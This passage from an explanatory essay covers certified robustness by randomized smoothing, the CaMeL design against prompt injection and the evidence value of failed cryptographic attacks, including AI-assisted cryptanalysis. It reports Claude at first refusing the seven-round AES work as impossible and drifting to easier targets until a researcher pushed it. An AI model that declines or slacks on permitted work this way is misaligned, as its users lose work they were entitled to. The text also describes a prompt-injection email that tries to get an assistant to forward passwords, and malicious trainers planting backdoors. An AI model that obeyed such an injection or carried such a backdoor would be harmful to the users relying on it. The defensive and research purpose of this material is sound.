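The defender still has to classify many copies, and the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies got the label "dog", we couldn't be sure that the next one would. At 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. An answer counted as certified only if it was correct and the guarantee reached the stated radius.

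| Radius | Certified answers | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy also falls. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, while an ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the certified share at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by having another model clean up the noisy images before they were classified. A certified answer doesn't become less reliable when somebody invents a stronger attack of the same class, unlike the published defences that better attacks later broke. But nearly three in ten photographs had no certified answer, even for such small changes.

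### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only changes smaller than R, and a sticker on a road sign can cause a much larger one. If the sticker covers 1,000 pixels of a photograph and changes each from black to white, the total change is about 32, or 50 times the radius in the example. That sticker would fill only 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels can also produce a large change by this measure, though a person would hardly notice.

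A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that a malicious trainer can make the model wrong on a chosen image and on everything near it. The model will then put most of the noisy copies in the same wrong class, and smoothing will certify that class. The trainer can do this for selected images without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. Even if the trainer is honest, an attacker who poisons the training data can defeat smoothing.

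The proof describes an ideal procedure, which the software a company runs may not match. If a bug made the noise half as strong as the defender believed, the program would calculate R with σ = 0.5 when the real value was 0.25, and every radius it reported would be twice what the proof supports. The proof also assumes that the noise really is random, so a defender who buys a certified system has to trust its random number generator. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit random number generation in training without being noticed.

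Finally, an attacker may only need the program to decline to answer, which it does when no class has a clear lead. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make this happen often, with a change slightly smaller than the radius. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out an availability attack, though it does rule out an integrity attack.

### CaMeL and guarantees for agents

Prompt injections have no natural equivalent of the radius R, because adding "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. CaMeL, a design for agents by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, therefore applies its guarantee to the system around the model (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

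Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to the address in Ana's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for it: find the minutes, find Ana's email, get the address, send the minutes.
2. A second language model reads Ana's email and extracts the address. It has no access to any tools.
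3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before anything leaves the system, the software checks a security policy. It might ask the user to approve an address that came from an email.

If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords, the second model may try to follow them, but it can only return text where the program expects an address. The program has no step for finding passwords, and nothing in the email can add one. This holds even if both models are very easy to trick, so nobody has to measure how well they resist injections.

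The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the software that runs the program works correctly, and somebody has written suitable policies. If a policy lets the assistant send minutes to any address, an attacker could receive them by putting a false address in the email. Users who have to approve too many actions may stop reading the approval requests.

CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of an answer. When a user asks for a summary of an email, hidden text in the email can make the summary false without changing any step of the program. CaMeL's protection depends heavily on the choice of rules, since only its strictest version stopped the data injection attacks described earlier.

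On AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues used, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The agent with CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. Some jobs don't suit the design. For example, if a user tells the assistant to follow whatever instructions an email contains, the guarantee no longer applies, because the plan has to come from the email.

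A red team testing such an agent is better off spending less time inventing new wordings for injections and more time looking for errors in the software that runs the program, policies that allow too much, and mislabeled data. An attacker who finds one of these may get around the guarantee without tricking the planning model.

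## Cryptography, where years of failed attacks are the accepted evidence

The proofs that a trainer can hide a backdoor in a model mostly assume that certain mathematical problems, such as forging a digital signature, are hard. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers believe it because capable people have spent years looking for fast solutions and found none. Nearly all the encryption in use today depends on the same kind of evidence, so cryptographers have had much longer than chatbot testers to think about how much a failed attack shows.

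### What makes a failed attack informative

RSA, a system from the 1970s, still protects much online banking. The owner of a key multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product can read the owner's messages. Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that recovering them from a 2,048-bit product would take many trillions of years. The estimate assumes the attacker has no better method than the known ones. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* (2024) that calling a problem "hard" usually means nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

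Most public-key systems in use rely on only three mathematical problems, so people looking for attacks concentrate on those. Someone who learned to factor large numbers quickly could attack thousands of products at once, so mathematicians, spies and criminals all have reason to look for a way to do it.

NIST also invites attacks by choosing its standards through open competitions. Designers publish every detail of their schemes, and their rivals try to break them. AES, a cipher that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, came out of one such contest in 2001. Another contest sought replacements for the systems that a large quantum computer could break. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reports that NIST selected four algorithms after six years and published the first three standards in August 2024. Researchers broke several of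 the other candidates during the contest.

Public challenges show how close attackers are getting. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of products for anyone to factor, with cash prizes. The prizes ended in 2007, but people still work on numbers of this kind. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. For the best published factoring method, the work needed for a number N grows roughly in proportion to

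exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one.

### Why the evidence is cleaner than in machine learning

Cryptographers agree in advance on what counts as a break. For a signature scheme, the attacker may ask for signatures on any messages, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the owner never signed. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. Judging an attack on a machine learning system can instead require deciding whether an answer contains half of the harmful details on a checklist, or polling five judges who disagree.

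AES also hasn't changed since 2001, so an attack that failed on it in 2005 is still evidence about the cipher people use now. But developers replace chatbots every few months, and Claude Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in the one study that compared them.

Partial attacks on a cipher give early warning of a full break. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers regularly attack versions with fewer. The most recently improved attacks break seven rounds and require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages per second. An attack on eight rounds would be a notable advance, but users would still have time to react. Testers of chatbots also report partial progress, as AISI did with Fable 5, but they have no scale for measuring how far a partial jailbreak is from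 a complete one.

Cryptographers can also add a safety margin by lengthening the key. Each extra bit in an AES key doubles the work of guessing it but adds almost no work for the user. No developer has found a setting that gives a chatbot a similar margin so easily.

Checking a claimed attack can still be difficult. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts attacks that run in a few hours, where the attacker can share the code, with small improvements to attacks that are too impractical to run. A machine-checked proof helps verify the improvements, but an expert has to check that the theorem states the right thing.

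### SIKE

SIKE let two computers agree on a secret key, using an idea that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. Each computer starts from a public elliptic curve (a type of equation whose solutions, called points, can be added together), follows a secret chain of maps to another curve, and publishes that curve. An attacker has to find the chain. For both computers to get the same key, each must also publish where its chain sends certain points.

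For eleven years nobody used those points to break the recommended version, although in 2017 the mathematician Christophe Petit showed that they could be used to recover the secret in some variants with lopsided settings. Microsoft later offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE.

In July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its contest. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used the published points and a known property of the starting curve. FedScoop's *NIST post-quantum algorithm candidate's future uncertain, with second attack proposed* reports that hiding this property might have stopped the attack, but Jao said two other researchers had already proposed an attack that didn't need the property.

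The attack's main mathematical tool was a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for reasons unrelated to cryptography, so most of what an attacker needed was available before SIKE existed. But nobody who knew this branch of geometry had thought of applying it. Few people worked on this kind of cryptography, and fewer still also knew the geometry, so in eleven years the scheme had received very little scrutiny from people with the relevant expertise.

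Much of the earlier effort had also gone into a slightly different problem, finding the chain between two curves without any extra points. As far as anybody knows, that problem is still hard. The failed attacks were sound evidence of its difficulty, but they were poor evidence that SIKE was secure, because SIKE gave attackers the extra points.

NIST had given limited weight to the failed attacks on SIKE. Lily Chen, who manages its cryptography group, told FedScoop that SIKE had seemed promising but needed more study before NIST could be confident enough to standardize it. This was a good decision, and the contest served its purpose by attracting attackers before governments and banks depended on the scheme.

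### Claude as a cryptanalyst

By 2026 researchers had begun using AI models in these searches, as they had in attacks on machine learning defences. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a later NIST contest. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics that nobody had exploited. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in the field.

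The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated cost of an attack before and after. (The figures for the two larger versions count basic computing operations, so they aren't directly comparable with the one for HAWK-256.)

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

An attack on the smallest version of HAWK came to require 67 million times less computation. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but restoring their intended security would mean doubling the size of the keys, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK later left the contest.

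The other attack was on seven-round AES, and the early runs found nothing. Claude at first refused to work on the problem because it considered progress impossible, and early runs ended with the explanation that AES was the most-studied cipher in existence. A researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas, and repeated this over the next few days when it drifted towards easier targets. Claude then found a way to make the best known attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster. The cipher hadn't changed between runs, so the early failures mostly reflected how hard Claude was trying. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was correct.

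### The lattice results of November 30

Two of the standards from 2024, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for producing signatures, depend on lattice problems. Both use versions of a problem called learning with errors, which involves solving hundreds of equations in hundreds of unknown whole numbers, with a small random error added to each answer. School algebra would be enough if the answers were exact, but combining equations to eliminate the unknowns also combines the errors, which soon obscure the solution.

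In the plain version of the problem, every coefficient is random. ML-KEM uses a repeating pattern to make its keys smaller and its calculations faster. In its smallest version, 1,024 coefficients determine a grid of 262,144. Cryptographers call a lattice with this kind of pattern a structured lattice.

The pattern might also help an attacker. In June 2026 the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted the response to this worry from the designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. They noted that the best known attacks did not use the pattern, so they analysed the problem as if the pattern weren't there. Their security estimate therefore relied partly on nobody having found a better attack that did use it.

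In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen claimed an efficient quantum attack on learning with errors, and two others found a fatal mistake in it eight days later. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024) reports that Craig Gentry, a leading lattice cryptographer, concluded that things were back to the status quo. Schneier (2024), writing in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* before the mistake came to light, was less comfortable because he thought lattice systems had been analyzed too little to justify confidence in them.

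On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an internal Claude model. One presents a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the cost grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but far more slowly than an exponential. An invented example shows why such an algorithm can be important in theory and useless in practice:

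| Size n | Exponential cost, 2^(n/5) | Quasi-polynomial cost, 2^((log₂ n)³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁰⁵ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2³²⁷⁷ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |
| 1,048,576 | 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵ | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ |

The new method wins easily at the largest size and loses badly at the smallest.

The new attack is not competitive against keys used in practice. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, told ITPro (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest settings. For scale, the observable universe contains around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable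 cryptography* reports that NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards on December 3.

The panel found that if NIST scaled the standards up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. It also expects improvements to the attack soon. Its main open question, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, is whether those improvements could ever reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. SIKE's users would have wanted this kind of early warning. Anyone who relies on ML-KEM now knows that its structure can matter, while the known attacks still take far too much computation to be practical.

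### The weaknesses announced on December 5

Older systems fared worse in the search. On December 2, US agencies announced that discoveries by AI companies had implications for cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate or widespread threat. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their tests of unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now.

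The two companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are or whether both found the same ones. The US government has called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and NIST has said it will retire the older algorithms sooner but has not given dates.

The weaknesses are in the mathematics and, as the companies point out, have always existed. Earlier searches missed them, and people reasonably took that as a sign that the systems were strong. The failed searches did show that the weaknesses were out of reach for the people who had looked, with the computers they had. That was a good reason to use the systems when all likely attackers had similar abilities, but a weaker one once attackers might have something better.

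A crude formula makes the ageing visible. Suppose that an attack exists, that every unit of effort has the same small chance of finding it, and that all values of this chance seemed equally plausible before anyone looked. A system that has survived E units of effort then survives F more with a probability of about

E / (E + F)

A system that has survived 25 years of attacks has a 25/35, or 71%, chance of lasting another ten years if the attacks continue at the same rate. If AI packs ten years of the old effort into every calendar year, the next decade brings 100 years' worth of effort, and the chance falls to 25/125, or 20%. It falls because the past effort is now a smaller part of the total, even though the system and its record haven't changed.

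The formula treats all effort as interchangeable, although one theorem from another field achieved more against SIKE than years of work by specialists. Models trained on much of the published mathematics may be especially good at finding such connections, in which case 20% is too optimistic. But the formula also assumes that an attack exists. Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, granted that cryptographers had misjudged the effort of attacks in the past because they didn't know certain tricks. He added that some problems may have no solution much faster than the known ones, in which case even a future AI would make no difference.

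### What survived the new searchers

When an AI model searches hard for an attack and fails, that is better evidence of security than a similar failure by weaker searchers. Anthropic reported no improvement in non-quantum attacks on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on unstructured ones. TheZvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes the panel's assessment that this is "meaningful evidence" for the security of mainstream unstructured systems. The search left Anthropic with less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. Since the search could lower confidence in one family of systems, its failure to find better attacks on another is some reason to trust that family more.

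Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Green had hoped for the same in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He thought the timing was nearly ideal, since the world is already choosing new systems and can still drop the ones that fail. Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, told the AFP news agency that it would be "a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived AI unscathed (The Standard, *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*).

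The strength of the new null results as evidence depends on how hard the models searched. The first runs on AES would have been almost worthless as evidence, and a reader who saw only their conclusion couldn't have known that. The panel therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each, which are the facts needed to estimate a detection probability. But the companies may become less willing to search at all. The Standard cites a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption, for fear of a breakthrough that could "melt the internet". Stopping would avoid creating a dangerous secret but leave defenders with older null results while others kept searching.

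The panel recommends preparing for some of the surviving systems to fail. It wants designers to make algorithms easy to replace, and to pair schemes that rest on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each of two schemes had a 20% chance of being broken within ten years, and the failures were independent, the combination would have a 4% chance. The real figure is probably higher, since a model good enough to break one may well be good enough to break the other.
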